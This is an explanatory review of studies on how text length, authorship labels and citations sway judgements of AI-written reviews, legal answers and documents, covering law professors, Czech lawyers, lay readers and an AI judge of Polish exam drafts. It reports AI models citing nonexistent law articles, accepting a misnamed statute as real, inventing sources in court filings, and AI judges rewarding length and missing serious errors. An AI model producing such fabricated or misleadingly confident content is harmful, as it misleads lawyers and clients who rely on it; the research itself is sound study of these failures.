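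Goldberg and colleagues warned that AI-written reviews could earn high ratings partly because they are long. Two later studies don't rule this out, because neither controlled for length. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) had an AI system comment on almost 19,000 reviews at the ICLR 2025 conference, mostly asking reviewers to make vague criticisms more specific. About 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, adding 80 words on average. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time.

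Unlike the padding, this added text was supposed to contain something new, and it often did. In one published example, a reviewer complained that a paper didn't go beyond classifying images. The AI system suggested two questions for the authors about other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted them in word for word. The questions give the authors something to answer, but they also make the review look more constructive than the reviewer's own thinking justifies.

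The other study covers reviews written entirely by AI. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, supplied one clearly labelled AI review for each of 22,977 papers at the AAAI-26 conference. In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews higher than human ones for thoroughness (by 0.48 on a 5-point scale) and for identifying technical errors (by 0.67). They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to make technical errors.

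The AI reviews were probably substantive. In a separate test on papers with planted errors, the system caught 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a model given a single prompt. But in written comments on the pilot, excessive length was among the most common complaints, and some respondents said it made extra work. People who have to act on a long review may mind its length more than volunteers who only have to score it, although knowing that a machine wrote the reviews may also have influenced these respondents.

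## Law professors choosing between AI and colleagues' answers

The padding trial at NeurIPS used human-written text, whereas *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) studied how experts judge AI text. In a blinded comparison, sixteen contract law professors preferred AI answers to their colleagues' answers about 75% of the time. The researchers then tested whether the style of the answers could explain this preference.

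### How the professors wrote and judged

The researchers invited all 60 professors who had taught from a particular contracts casebook in the previous four years, and 16, from 14 US law schools, took part. Each first submitted eight questions of the kind that first-year students ask after class, with a model answer to each. The researchers picked 40 questions, ten in each of four categories: what a case or statute says, what a doctrine means, how the law applies to invented facts, and the policy behind a rule. One question was whether someone who promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz still owes the prize if he shouts "I REVOKE!" when the swimmers are halfway there.

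In the second stage, each professor answered ten questions that colleagues had written, with instructions to spend no more than three minutes on each and to avoid research if they could. Two Google AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions. NotebookLM mostly runs on the same model but draws on documents the user supplies, in this case the casebook. Both were leading systems when the professors judged them in August 2025, but they are now well out of date.

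In the third stage, the professors saw a question with two unsigned answers side by side, and chose the one they would rather give to a student. Their instructions were to consider clarity, accuracy and usefulness for teaching, "but ultimately go with your holistic judgment". They could not declare a tie, and they never judged their own answers. They could flag either answer as bad enough to harm a student's learning. In a trial run, each choice took about 45 seconds.

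The professors made 2,918 choices, some of them between two AI answers. Gemini won 75.9% of its comparisons with professors, and NotebookLM won 74.8%. Every judge chose AI over professors at least 56% of the time. Individual professors won between 3% and 51% of their comparisons with AI. On average, judges flagged 3.5% of AI answers and 12.1% of professors' answers as harmful, though the rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

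### Which features went with winning

Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of each answer, using only its words and sentence forms and not its meaning. They fitted a logistic model of choice like the one described earlier, but with seven cues and no separate term for quality:

log odds(A chosen over B) = Σ b_k × (z_kA − z_kB)

Here z_kA is answer A's value on feature k, and b_k is that feature's weight. The researchers standardized the features, so each weight gives the effect of a difference of one standard deviation.

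The researchers define three of the features. Length is the logarithm of the answer's length, so the model uses ratios (twice as long, half as long) instead of the number of extra words. Clarity is the Flesch reading-ease score, which is higher for shorter sentences and words with fewer syllables. Pedagogical support is the rate of question marks plus the rate of scaffolding, a teachers' term for guiding a learner through a problem in steps. They name the other four without giving formulas, so the descriptions of those four in this table are guesses based on the names.

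| Feature | What it measures | Coefficient (95% interval) | Chance of winning an otherwise even choice if one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Logarithm of length | 0.634 (0.474 to 0.795) | 65% |
| Pedagogical support | Question marks and scaffolding | −0.371 (−0.506 to −0.236) | 41% |
| Clarity | Flesch reading ease | −0.262 (−0.391 to −0.133) | 43% |
| Confident tone | Probably words expressing certainty | 0.060 (−0.029 to 0.148) | 51% |
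| Legal anchors | Probably references to cases and statutes | −0.058 (−0.145 to 0.029) | 49% |
| Reasoning nuance | Probably qualifying words such as "unless" | 0.018 (−0.061 to 0.097) | 50% |
| Structural organization | Probably signposts such as "first" | −0.006 (−0.115 to 0.102) | 50% |

Only length, pedagogical support and clarity are statistically significant (all at p < 0.0001). Length has the largest coefficient and is the only one of the three that professors favoured.

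The length coefficient, 0.634, is easy to misread because log length was standardized. It is the effect of one standard deviation, which multiplies an answer's odds of winning by 1.89. Salinas and colleagues don't report how large a standard deviation is in words, but the professors' model answers from the first stage allow a rough guess. Half of them had between 50 and 108 words, which would make one standard deviation a factor of about 1.8 if the logarithms were normally distributed. Doubling an answer's length would then raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 68%. The true figure could be higher, because the AI answers probably varied less in length than the professors' did. If log length had not been standardized, the same coefficient would mean that doubling the length multiplies the odds by about 1.55, which raises the chance from 50% to 61%.

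On clarity, the professors tended to choose the text that the formula rates as harder to read, which is surprising if readers mistake processing fluency for truth. But the formula counts syllables, and legal terms have many. A contracts professor reads "promissory estoppel" without effort, although it has seven syllables in two words. A lower score may therefore mean that the answer uses the correct terms.

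### Predicted and observed win rates

To find out how much of the AI advantage style could explain, the researchers used the fitted model to predict, from the seven features alone, the probability that the AI answer in each pair would beat the professor's. They then sorted the pairs into ten groups by predicted probability and compared each group's average prediction with how often the AI answer had won.

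AI consistently won more often than predicted from the seven features, and the gap was largest in the group where style favoured it least. Salinas and colleagues conclude that the features explain only part of AI's advantage and that content plausibly explains the rest.

The gap is larger in the lowest group partly because the same advantage in log odds adds more percentage points near 50% than near 100%. Suppose AI answers have a constant advantage of 0.8 in log odds that the model leaves out. AI would then win 65% of the time where the model predicts 45%, but 93% where it predicts 85%. So the pattern doesn't show that content matters more when style is unfavourable.

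The length coefficient suggests that length isn't the whole explanation. For length alone to produce a 75% win rate, AI answers would have to be about 1.8 standard deviations longer than the professors', or nearly three times as long on the rough guess above. The target length for AI answers was about 90 words, so the professors' answers would have to average just over 30. The model answers the professors wrote in the first stage averaged about 90 words. They may have written less in the second stage, but probably not that much less.

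The rest of the gap includes some style as well, because the seven features don't capture all of it. A professor typing for three minutes may write abrupt sentences or put the main point last, and a judge could mark the answer down for this even if both answers stated the same law. On the other hand, the model has no term for whether an answer came from AI, so the effect it attributes to length may come from some unmeasured quality. The coefficient for pedagogical support could mislead in a similar way. If the professors' answers contained more questions than the AI answers, question marks would predict losing even if no judge minded them.

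In *The Uncomfortable Lesson of "Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers"*, a commentary on the study, Boston says the analysis "weakens the simplest version" of the objection that professors merely liked polished writing, but doesn't prove deep legal understanding. That seems right if polish means the seven measured features.

### Whether length stands for content

One of the 40 questions asks when an offer is irrevocable. A hurried professor might mention only the case where someone has paid to keep the offer open. A longer answer could also cover a merchant's signed promise not to withdraw an offer and an offer that the other side has already begun to perform, so a judge who chose it would be choosing a more complete statement of the law.

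Julian Nyarko, who led the study, thinks this happened often. In Stanford Law School's podcast interview *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, he said that the AI answers were often more complete and covered edge cases and exceptions, while instructors' answers were "quite often straight to the point". This is his impression from reading the answers, not a measurement, but it is plausible because the professors had three minutes and the AI models had no such limit. The prompts also told the models to avoid filler, so their extra words were less likely to be padding than those in the NeurIPS trial.

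The researchers tried to keep length from affecting the judges' choices. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* reports that they calibrated the AI answers to match the length and structure of human ones. They told the models to write 50 to 108 words, ideally about 90, and up to 155 if the question needed it. The lower limit excludes very short answers, but a quarter of the professors' own model answers had fewer than 50 words. If the professors wrote similar answers in the second stage, most of the very short ones that judges saw came from people. The calibration matched typical lengths but did not match the lengths of the two answers within each pair.

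If longer answers won mainly because they were more complete, length might help most on questions with several conditions or exceptions, and least on a question like whether a counteroffer ends the original offer. Salinas and colleagues report only one length coefficient for all questions. The AI advantage was nearly the same in every category, with Gemini winning 77% on questions about cases and statutes and 74% on hypotheticals. This doesn't show whether length helped more on complex questions, because "Can you explain UCC 2-207?" counts as a question about a statute, and a complete answer could run for pages.

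NotebookLM had the casebook and was held to the same word limits as Gemini, yet professors chose its answers over Gemini's only 40% of the time, and 42% when the casebook contained the answer. The researchers suggest that Gemini may already have known first-year contract law well enough, or that the long text distracted NotebookLM. If so, the casebook may not have made NotebookLM's answers more accurate, and we can't tell from this comparison whether the professors would have noticed greater accuracy.

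### What the result for structure covers

The near-zero coefficient for structural organization is weak evidence about the effect of headings or bullet points, because the researchers instructed both models to avoid bullet points and standardized the typography and formatting of all answers before anyone judged them. Most answers were also around 90 words, so few would have needed a heading. The feature must have measured differences in wording within short paragraphs. Professors might still prefer a four-page memo with headings to the same memo without them.

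The result for legal anchors is a little more informative, if the feature does count references to cases and statutes. Even at the upper end of its interval, an answer with one standard deviation more references has only a 51% chance of winning. These professors apparently didn't reward references for their own sake. But they knew the leading cases in the casebook, so they didn't need a citation to judge whether a statement was right. The tax lawyer, who hasn't opened most of her eleven rulings, is in a weaker position to judge.

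### Preference without an answer key

The professors were choosing an answer for a student, and the researchers deliberately did not check the answers against a key. They argue that two opposing answers to a legal question can both be good, so answers should be judged by the standards that professionals share. This is reasonable for policy questions. But the professors who wrote the questions had labelled 24 of the 40 as having a clear answer. For those, the researchers could have counted errors and checked whether the professors judging the answers were more likely to miss errors in longer ones.

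The harm flags are the nearest substitute. AI answers received far fewer of them, which may mean that they contained fewer serious mistakes or that the judges noticed fewer. Reading two 90-word answers at a normal pace takes most of 45 seconds, although the judges saw all the pairs for one question together and had probably already read some of the answers. Under these conditions, judges could miss a subtle legal mistake in a fluent answer and might see a professor's abrupt answer as careless.

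In the same interview, Nyarko described a case of this from a different project. He had a Claude model draft venture financing agreements, which were much longer than the answers in the study. Nyarko teaches contracts but doesn't specialize in venture financing, and the drafts looked fine to him. A colleague who does specialize in it called the company charter "total trash". Nyarko said the drafts improved greatly once his team gave the model standard industry documents to work from. He presented this as anecdote, but it suggests that general legal expertise may not be enough to spot the flaws in a plausible draft.

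Salinas and colleagues cite agreement between judges as evidence that a shared professional standard guided their choices. Pairs of judges who saw the same two answers agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on cases and statutes, and 65% on doctrine and hypotheticals. The researchers compare these rates with the lowest agreement mathematically possible given Gemini's win rate, which is 52% for two answers where 76% of judges chose Gemini.

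Two judges who each picked Gemini 76% of the time, with no shared view of the particular answers, would agree by chance in about 64% of cases (0.76² + 0.24²). Agreement is well above that on policy questions but only slightly above it in the other categories. Even high agreement could reflect a shared bias rather than a shared standard, because judges who all favoured longer answers would also agree.

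The researchers also checked whether better professors were less likely to prefer the AI answers, measuring quality by how often each professor's own answers won. They found no clear trend, though with only sixteen judges they could have missed a moderate one. Nothing in the results suggests that the strongest contracts teachers saw flaws in the AI answers that the others missed.

### Objections to the sample and the replies

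Published reactions have mostly been favourable. Above the Law's *Did Chat GPT Just Replace Law School Office Hours* (2026) asked whether the sample was big enough, and what students would lose by not talking to a professor. The sample is large enough to show that these sixteen people preferred these AI answers. Every judge leaned that way, and the result hardly changed when the researchers excluded the 14 answers, out of 153 written by professors, where the professor didn't teach the subject or had to look something up.

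It is less certain that other professors would agree. The participants came from top-ranked schools more often than the full group of sixty did (38% against 22%). They were also apparently co-authors, since the paper lists sixteen authors from fourteen law schools other than Stanford, and the participants match both numbers. They therefore knew that the study compared AI with professors. Nyarko said that none of them reported being able to identify the AI answers, and that the researchers had deleted obvious giveaways such as disclaimers that the model isn't a lawyer, but he said it was hard to be sure.

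Results may also differ in other fields. Nyarko mentioned an earlier study by his colleague Lisa Ouellette in which AI models did less well on questions about intellectual property. Salinas and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the methods of earlier studies, many of which scored answers against a rubric or used models that did not reason before answering. To cover newer models, they used another AI model, Llama-4 Maverick, as the judge, and every AI system it assessed beat the professors on average. It agreed with the majority of professors about as often as the most typical professor did. But the researchers acknowledge that AI judges tend to favour long answers, so this test can't show whether the AI systems' advantage comes from content.

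Salinas and colleagues suggest randomizing the style of answers in future work, which would give much better evidence about length than the regression. The existing data, which they offer to share on request, could also help. Some of the choices were between Gemini and NotebookLM, and neither had to write in three minutes. If professors favoured the longer answer in those pairs too, their colleagues' haste could not explain the preference, though the longer answer might still have contained more legal content.

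## Lawyers rating short and long documents labelled human or AI

Unlike the contracts professors, who didn't know which answers came from AI, a lawyer checking an AI draft knows its source, and this could change how she judges its length. She may see a long memo as thorough if a colleague wrote it and as filler if a chatbot did. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024) asked 75 Czech lawyers and law students to rate two legal documents, one short and one verbose. One was labelled human-crafted and the other AI-generated, though people had written both.

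### Two documents with exchanged labels

Both documents were acknowledgements of debt, in which a tenant confirms owing a landlord 25,000 Czech crowns in rent. Both met the legal requirements. The brief one had about 200 words. The verbose one had about 250, and explained how the debt arose in more detail and in a more structured form. The brief document also contained a deliberate grammatical error, a doubled pronoun.

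The researchers randomly divided the participants into two groups with similar shares of students and lawyers. One group of 39 people rated the brief document with an AI label and the verbose one with a human label. The other group, of 36 people, rated the same documents with the labels swapped. Every document had a label in highlighted capitals at the top and bottom of the page.

Participants rated each document's correctness and language quality from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Correctness covered whether the document met the legal requirements and was factually and formally coherent. Language quality covered grammar, style and the choice of words for a legally binding text. Because both documents were valid, the scores measure perceived correctness but not how well participants could tell valid documents from invalid ones.

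| Document and label | Raters | Correctness | Language quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, labelled AI | 39 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Verbose, labelled human | 39 | 4.87 | 4.64 |
| Brief, labelled human | 36 | 4.50 | 4.44 |
| Verbose, labelled AI | 36 | 4.44 | 4.11 |

The paper's text reverses the table's two language scores for AI-labelled documents, giving 4.11 for the brief document and 3.85 for the verbose one. This is almost certainly a mistake, since only the table's order reproduces the paper's overall averages (4.13 for the brief document and 4.39 for the verbose one). The mistake matters because the order in the text would mean that raters thought less of the language in an AI-labelled document when it was longer.

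Lawyers gave the verbose document an average of 4.67 for correctness and the brief one 4.24. The label made a similar difference, with the two documents together averaging 4.69 when labelled human and 4.21 when labelled AI. The preference for the human label was statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

When the verbose document had the human label, 26 of 39 people scored it as more correct than the brief one, and nobody scored it lower. When it had the AI label, 7 people scored it higher, 9 scored it lower and 20 gave both documents the same score. The preference for the verbose document disappeared, and its average score fell just below that of the brief document labelled human.

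Simple arithmetic separates the two effects. Let L be the number of points that the verbose text adds and H the number that the human label adds, and suppose that neither changes the other. Then:

L + H = 4.87 − 4.00 = 0.87

L − H = 4.44 − 4.50 = −0.06

This makes L, the effect of length, about 0.40 and H, the effect of the human label, about 0.47. The verbose document labelled AI scored slightly lower than the brief one labelled human because the human label added slightly more to the rating than the extra fifty words did. For language quality, L is 0.23 and H is 0.56, and the slip in the brief document may account for part of L.

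### Does length count against a machine?

Harasta and colleagues suggest that lawyers associate length with precision and eloquence when a person writes the document, but see it in an AI document as a sign of "uncertainty and an inability to operate in the legal domain".

The verbose text gained slightly more under the AI label than under the human label, the opposite of what we would expect if that explanation were right. On correctness it gained 0.44 points under the AI label and 0.37 under the human label. On language it gained 0.26 and 0.20. Harasta and colleagues report significance tests for the label, but none for whether the label changed the effect of length.

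Such a test would have been weak anyway. Nobody rated both documents under the same label, so comparing the gains means comparing different people, and one unusually generous group could create or hide a difference. The scale also stops at 5, which left the verbose document with a human label almost no room to score higher, so any extra credit raters gave for length in a document labelled human could have gone unrecorded. The ratings therefore neither support the explanation nor rule it out.

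The participants' written comments don't support the theory either. When the documents were labelled as AI, participants criticised the brief one more than the verbose one for its coherence, logical structure and formal correctness. The researchers think lawyers saw the brief text as evidence that AI can't handle legal language. But if so, lawyers would be treating both brevity and length as signs of incompetence in an AI, and it is hard to see what result would count against the theory.

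Their other, simpler explanation for the preference is that lawyers may want a document to state everything expressly, because much of civil law consists of default rules that the parties can change by agreement. One participant called the verbose document "clearer and in some aspects more detailed". If so, the lawyers were rewarding content and structure, and the study provides little evidence about length as a surface cue.

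In their comments, no lawyer wrote that a document failed to meet the legal requirements, whichever label it had. Their complaints about AI-labelled documents were mostly about matters of taste, such as wording and formal details. A reviewer who responds to the label this way might send AI drafts back for rewording more often without catching more legal mistakes.

The human label raised correctness ratings by 0.31 points among lawyers and 0.62 points among students, but the difference between the two groups wasn't significant (p = 0.22).

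### Shorter advice that people were readier to follow

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) suggests that longer texts don't always persuade more, because people in its experiments did not prefer lawyers' advice to ChatGPT's, even though the lawyers' answers were longer. ChatGPT answered 18 questions, six each on traffic, planning and property law, and three British lawyers each answered the six in their own field. The lawyers' answers averaged 170 words and ChatGPT's 124. Laypeople living in the UK then read nine answers from each source and rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on them.

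| What participants knew | Participants | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source stated | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Source hidden, repeat experiment | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

With the source hidden, participants were more willing to act on the shorter advice, and the result held up with new participants. Something else outweighed any advantage the longer advice gained from its length. This doesn't mean brevity persuades, because the answers also differed in content, tone and wording.

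Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. They measured complexity with Lix, a readability index that adds the average number of words per sentence to the percentage of words longer than six letters. ChatGPT's answers averaged 72, which counts as very difficult, and the lawyers' averaged 57. The contracts professors also tended to choose answers that a readability formula rated harder to read. But Schneiders and colleagues didn't vary complexity separately, and they mention other possible reasons, including that ChatGPT's answers sound confident where lawyers hedge. Joshua Krook, one of Schneiders's co-authors, told Lawyers Weekly that people may also have liked the conciseness.

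The researchers didn't check whether the advice was accurate, and one published pair of answers shows why that matters. A man asks about his father's ticket under section 5(1)(a) of "the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepts this name and explains what the section supposedly prohibits. The lawyer infers that the ticket probably refers to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and explains what that act says. This reasoning adds length to the answer, and a layperson can't easily tell that it is worth reading.

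Stating the source raised ratings of both kinds of advice, but it raised the lawyers' by 0.56 points and ChatGPT's by only 0.19, which removed most of ChatGPT's lead. The evidence that the label changed the comparison is weak (p = 0.04, Bayes factor 1.6). Still, the Czech study had no unlabelled documents, so its gap of about half a point could be a penalty for AI, a bonus for human authors or some of each.

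### Do people still mark down AI text?

Both experiments used material from 2024 or earlier, and lawyers have had much more contact with AI since then. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports a March 2026 survey in which most US federal judges said they used AI for work. No one appears to have repeated the Czech experiment with lawyers who are used to current models.

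The closest newer work is Schilke and Reimann's *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025). In a summary for the University of Arizona, they describe 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including legal analysts, in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. The drop in trust was smaller but still present among participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, so greater familiarity may only weaken the effect. However, Schilke and Reimann measured trust in a person, not the perceived correctness of a document.

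Studies of laypeople that did measure judgements of a text disagree:

| Study | What people judged | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|
| *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) | Advice, 500 participants | Quality 3.60 with an AI label, 3.91 with a human one |
| *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) | Financial advice | AI advice rated about half a standard deviation better with an expert label than with none |
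| *Label Over Logic?* (2026) | Comments containing logical fallacies, 505 participants | More trust in fallacies with a human label |
| Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* | Answers to economic questions | No systematic preference for human answers |
| Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author* | Short fiction, 254 participants | No reliable effect on average ratings |

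The fallacy study comes closest to the problem of expert review, because the researchers knew that the reasoning was bad. An AI label apparently made people less likely to be persuaded by it. But every comment contained a fallacy, so participants may have become more careful or just more suspicious of anything labelled AI.

None of these results shows how a label affects readers' judgement of length. In the advice study, the label had a similar effect whether a person or a model had written the text (p = 0.096 for the difference between the two effects). If AI and human advice differ in style, this is consistent with the Czech averages, where the label lowered both documents' scores by about the same amount.

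### When every draft comes from AI

In ordinary checking, the reviewer knows that all the drafts come from AI. The label can make her stricter, but it can't help her tell the drafts apart, while length still can, or can seem to. In the Czech study, people who saw the AI label rated the verbose document 4.44 for correctness and the brief one 4.00. The longer text kept an advantage even when people were told it came from AI, although some of that advantage was real detail. To correct for padding, a reviewer would have to give less weight to length specifically, much as auditors may give less weight to a memo they know is slanted.

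A lawyer who reads AI drafts all day may also lose some of her general suspicion of them. The Czech participants saw an AI label next to a human one, which encouraged them to look for a difference, but she sees no such contrast.

*Nearly half of in-house legal professionals report internal conflict because of AI*, in ABA Journal, describes a survey of in-house legal departments by the staffing firm Paragon Legal. Only one in five respondents placed high trust in AI-generated legal work, and two-thirds had needed to override or correct it. Yet courts keep finding invented sources in AI-drafted submissions, and Suttle's *Judge Dread?* mentions a database of 1,598 such cases. Some of them involve people without a lawyer, and nobody knows how many careful submissions there were for each bad one, so we can't use the figure to estimate how often lawyers skip the check. But the cases do show that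 people sometimes fail to check a text even when they know it came from AI.

Specific warnings may do more than a general label. In a Boston University experiment described by Scientific American, researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarizes academic sources wrongly and struggles with complex maths. The students then checked the summaries more often, but not the maths. Experience may have a similar effect. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a survey of 380 law students in India, those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often, though students who check more will also find more fabrications.

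*From Process to Evidence* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, such as misquoting a case, from errors of omission, such as leaving out an authority that should have decided the question. A reviewer can check a quotation against its source, but to find a missing authority she has to redo the research. It is therefore risky to respond to wordy AI drafts by trusting shorter ones. If a model shortens a tax memo by dropping an exception, the lawyer won't be able to tell from the memo that the exception exists.

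## Whether citations make wrong answers more believable

A reviewer can look up a citation, which she can't do with length or headings. The tax lawyer sees at a glance that a memo cites a ruling, and she can check within seconds whether the ruling exists by searching a database. But she has to read the ruling to find out whether it supports the deduction.

### Sources beside right and wrong answers

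The experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, cited earlier for its result on explanations, also varied sources. Kim and her colleagues published their analysis plan in advance and recruited 308 US adults through Prolific in August 2024. Each participant answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. In a pilot, each question had been answered correctly by fewer than half of the participants.

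Each question came with a response from "Theta", a fictitious AI system. The researchers had prepared the responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. The responses gave a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources, and every participant saw all eight combinations. The researchers asked participants not to search the web themselves and didn't tell them that Theta was wrong half the time.

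| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

The negative differences come from the choice of questions, since most people found the wrong answers more plausible to begin with, so the changes between rows are more informative. Unlike explanations, sources raised agreement with right answers but lowered it with wrong ones, and the difference between these two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002).

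Whether to show sources alone or with an explanation depends on how often the AI is right. Participants reached the correct answer 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and an explanation. If Theta had been right 80% of the time and people had accepted its answers at the same rates, they would have been correct 65.1% of the time with sources alone and 68.5% with the explanation added. On the same assumption, the two formats lead to equal accuracy when the AI is right about 57% of the time.

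The sources in this experiment were unusually good. All of them existed and were relevant, and they tended to be accurate even when Theta's answer was wrong, so a participant who opened one could often discover the mistake. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, and participants clicked on none of the sources in 74% of the responses that included them.

When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked a source gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw sources but didn't click and 19.5% when there were no sources. Clicking probably helped, but people chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway.

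Sources also made wrong answers look better supported. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised the average rating of how well it justified the answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7. Participants' confidence in their own final answers rose from 4.92 to 5.43. Yet fewer participants agreed with the wrong answers when sources were included, a drop that a study measuring only ratings would have missed.

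Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. The researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, and only three questions had them, so the difference could partly reflect the questions themselves. But it suggests that some readers can catch a mistake without opening a source.

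### Broken, random and irrelevant citations

Kim and colleagues warn that fake or broken sources might make a response look more trustworthy. Li and Aral (2025) tested this in *Human Trust in AI Search* with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, on nine topics such as inflation and vaccine schedules. Some saw no references, while others saw references that the researchers randomly made either valid or invalid, meaning invented, broken or otherwise wrong.

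References increased trust, which Li and Aral measured by asking whether a response was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The effects of valid and invalid references did not differ significantly. The increase in trust was larger among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology, so it may be smaller among specialists. It was significant for only three of the nine topics: inflation policy, police oversight and jobs lost to AI.

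This is good evidence that references can make text seem more correct even when the references are bad. It is weaker evidence about wrong answers, because the researchers varied the references and not the accuracy of the text, so text with bad references could still be correct.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, also varied the number of citations. In March 2024, 303 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to web pages that a search engine had found for the answer, while others saw citations to random pages from other people's questions.

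Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They rated answers with random citations lower than answers with relevant ones. The statistical tests treat about 3,040 ratings as if each came from a different person, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

According to the abstract, trust increased even when the citations were random, but the main text supports this less clearly. Its only direct comparison is between answers with random citations that participants had checked and answers with no citations. These averaged 7.55 and 7.73, and the difference was not significant. So random citations apparently did not increase trust once participants had checked them.

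Participants could see a citation's web address just by moving the mouse over its bracketed number. Until they did, random and relevant citations looked identical. Participants checked the citations in only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), though 42% of participants who saw citations checked at least once. People who found one irrelevant page may have trusted later answers less, which would help explain why random citations lowered trust overall.

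Public votes cover more realistic questions but are weaker evidence about causes. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (*Search Arena*, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on pairs of answers from AI systems that search the web. They added differences in citations to the kind of logistic choice model described earlier. Answers with more citations won more often, with a coefficient of 0.209, compared with 0.334 for length. Both coefficients are on normalised scales, so they don't give the effect of one extra citation or word.

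For about 800 conversations, a language model then compared each cited page with the claim it was attached to. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. That fits the data, but the coefficients could be similar for other reasons. If the language model mislabelled some citations, the two groups would look more alike than they are. Some of the "irrelevant" pages covered a related subject or came close to supporting the claim, so a voter who opened one might reasonably have been satisfied. Answers that make more claims also have room for more citations of both kinds, so a preference for fuller answers could raise both coefficients.

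### Specialists who judge the citations

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in 12,249 choices between answers about science, made by 102 researchers who could open the cited papers. After adjustment for length and content, an answer was 3.5 percentage points less likely to be chosen if its lead in number of citations was one standard deviation larger. It was 1.8 points more likely to be chosen if its lead in how evenly the citations were spread across sources was larger by a similar amount. These researchers apparently preferred a range of papers to repeated citations of a few.

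A smaller set of 169 choices by annotators with PhD-level training gave similar results. In this set, Hou and colleagues could also count mismatches, where a citation number in the text had no entry in the reference list or an entry had no citation number in the text. A one-standard-deviation difference in mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. Four AI judges given the same pairs did not penalize mismatches to a comparable degree.

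The contract law professors described earlier also showed no clear preference for answers with more legal references. These findings are all correlations, but they suggest that specialists don't simply reward the number of citations. They don't settle whether specialists notice bad citations, which is a separate question since a reader can spot a mismatched list without opening the sources.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) addresses this more directly. It tested three AI models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment on a case. The official examining committee marked the drafts, and so did another model, GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and a list of correct answers. Up to 30 of the 100 points were for choosing and applying the right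 legal provisions.

| Model that wrote the judgment | Provisions, committee | Provisions, GPT-4o | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

The committee gave the three zeros for different reasons. Claude cited articles that don't exist. GPT-4.1 relied on provisions already named in the exam question and added rulings that were irrelevant or misapplied. Bielik, a smaller Polish model, cited provisions from the question without interpreting them. Only Claude's zero clearly involved invented law, and the other two came mostly from failing to connect real law to the case.

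GPT-4o's comments help explain the gap, because they show that it sometimes noticed a problem but underestimated its importance. It wrote that Claude's provisions were "not fully elaborated, though correctly referenced". It noticed that Bielik had relied on the wrong paragraph of Article 107, but called this "a minor discrepancy" and deducted two points. The error mattered a great deal, because the answer key used the other paragraph to decide that the bidder should have had a chance to complete its documents. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may mark better.

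The committee's severity may not show that experts generally resist the cue, because its members looked past the citations under favourable conditions. They knew the law, had an official marking scheme that made provisions a separate item, and knew that AI had written the drafts. Knowing this may have made them mark more harshly, though they denied it. Karp and colleagues report that the drafts at first seemed legally valid even to the committee, but that this impression disappeared on closer reading. This suggests that expertise protected the committee mainly because its members read closely, which the tax lawyer may not have time to do.

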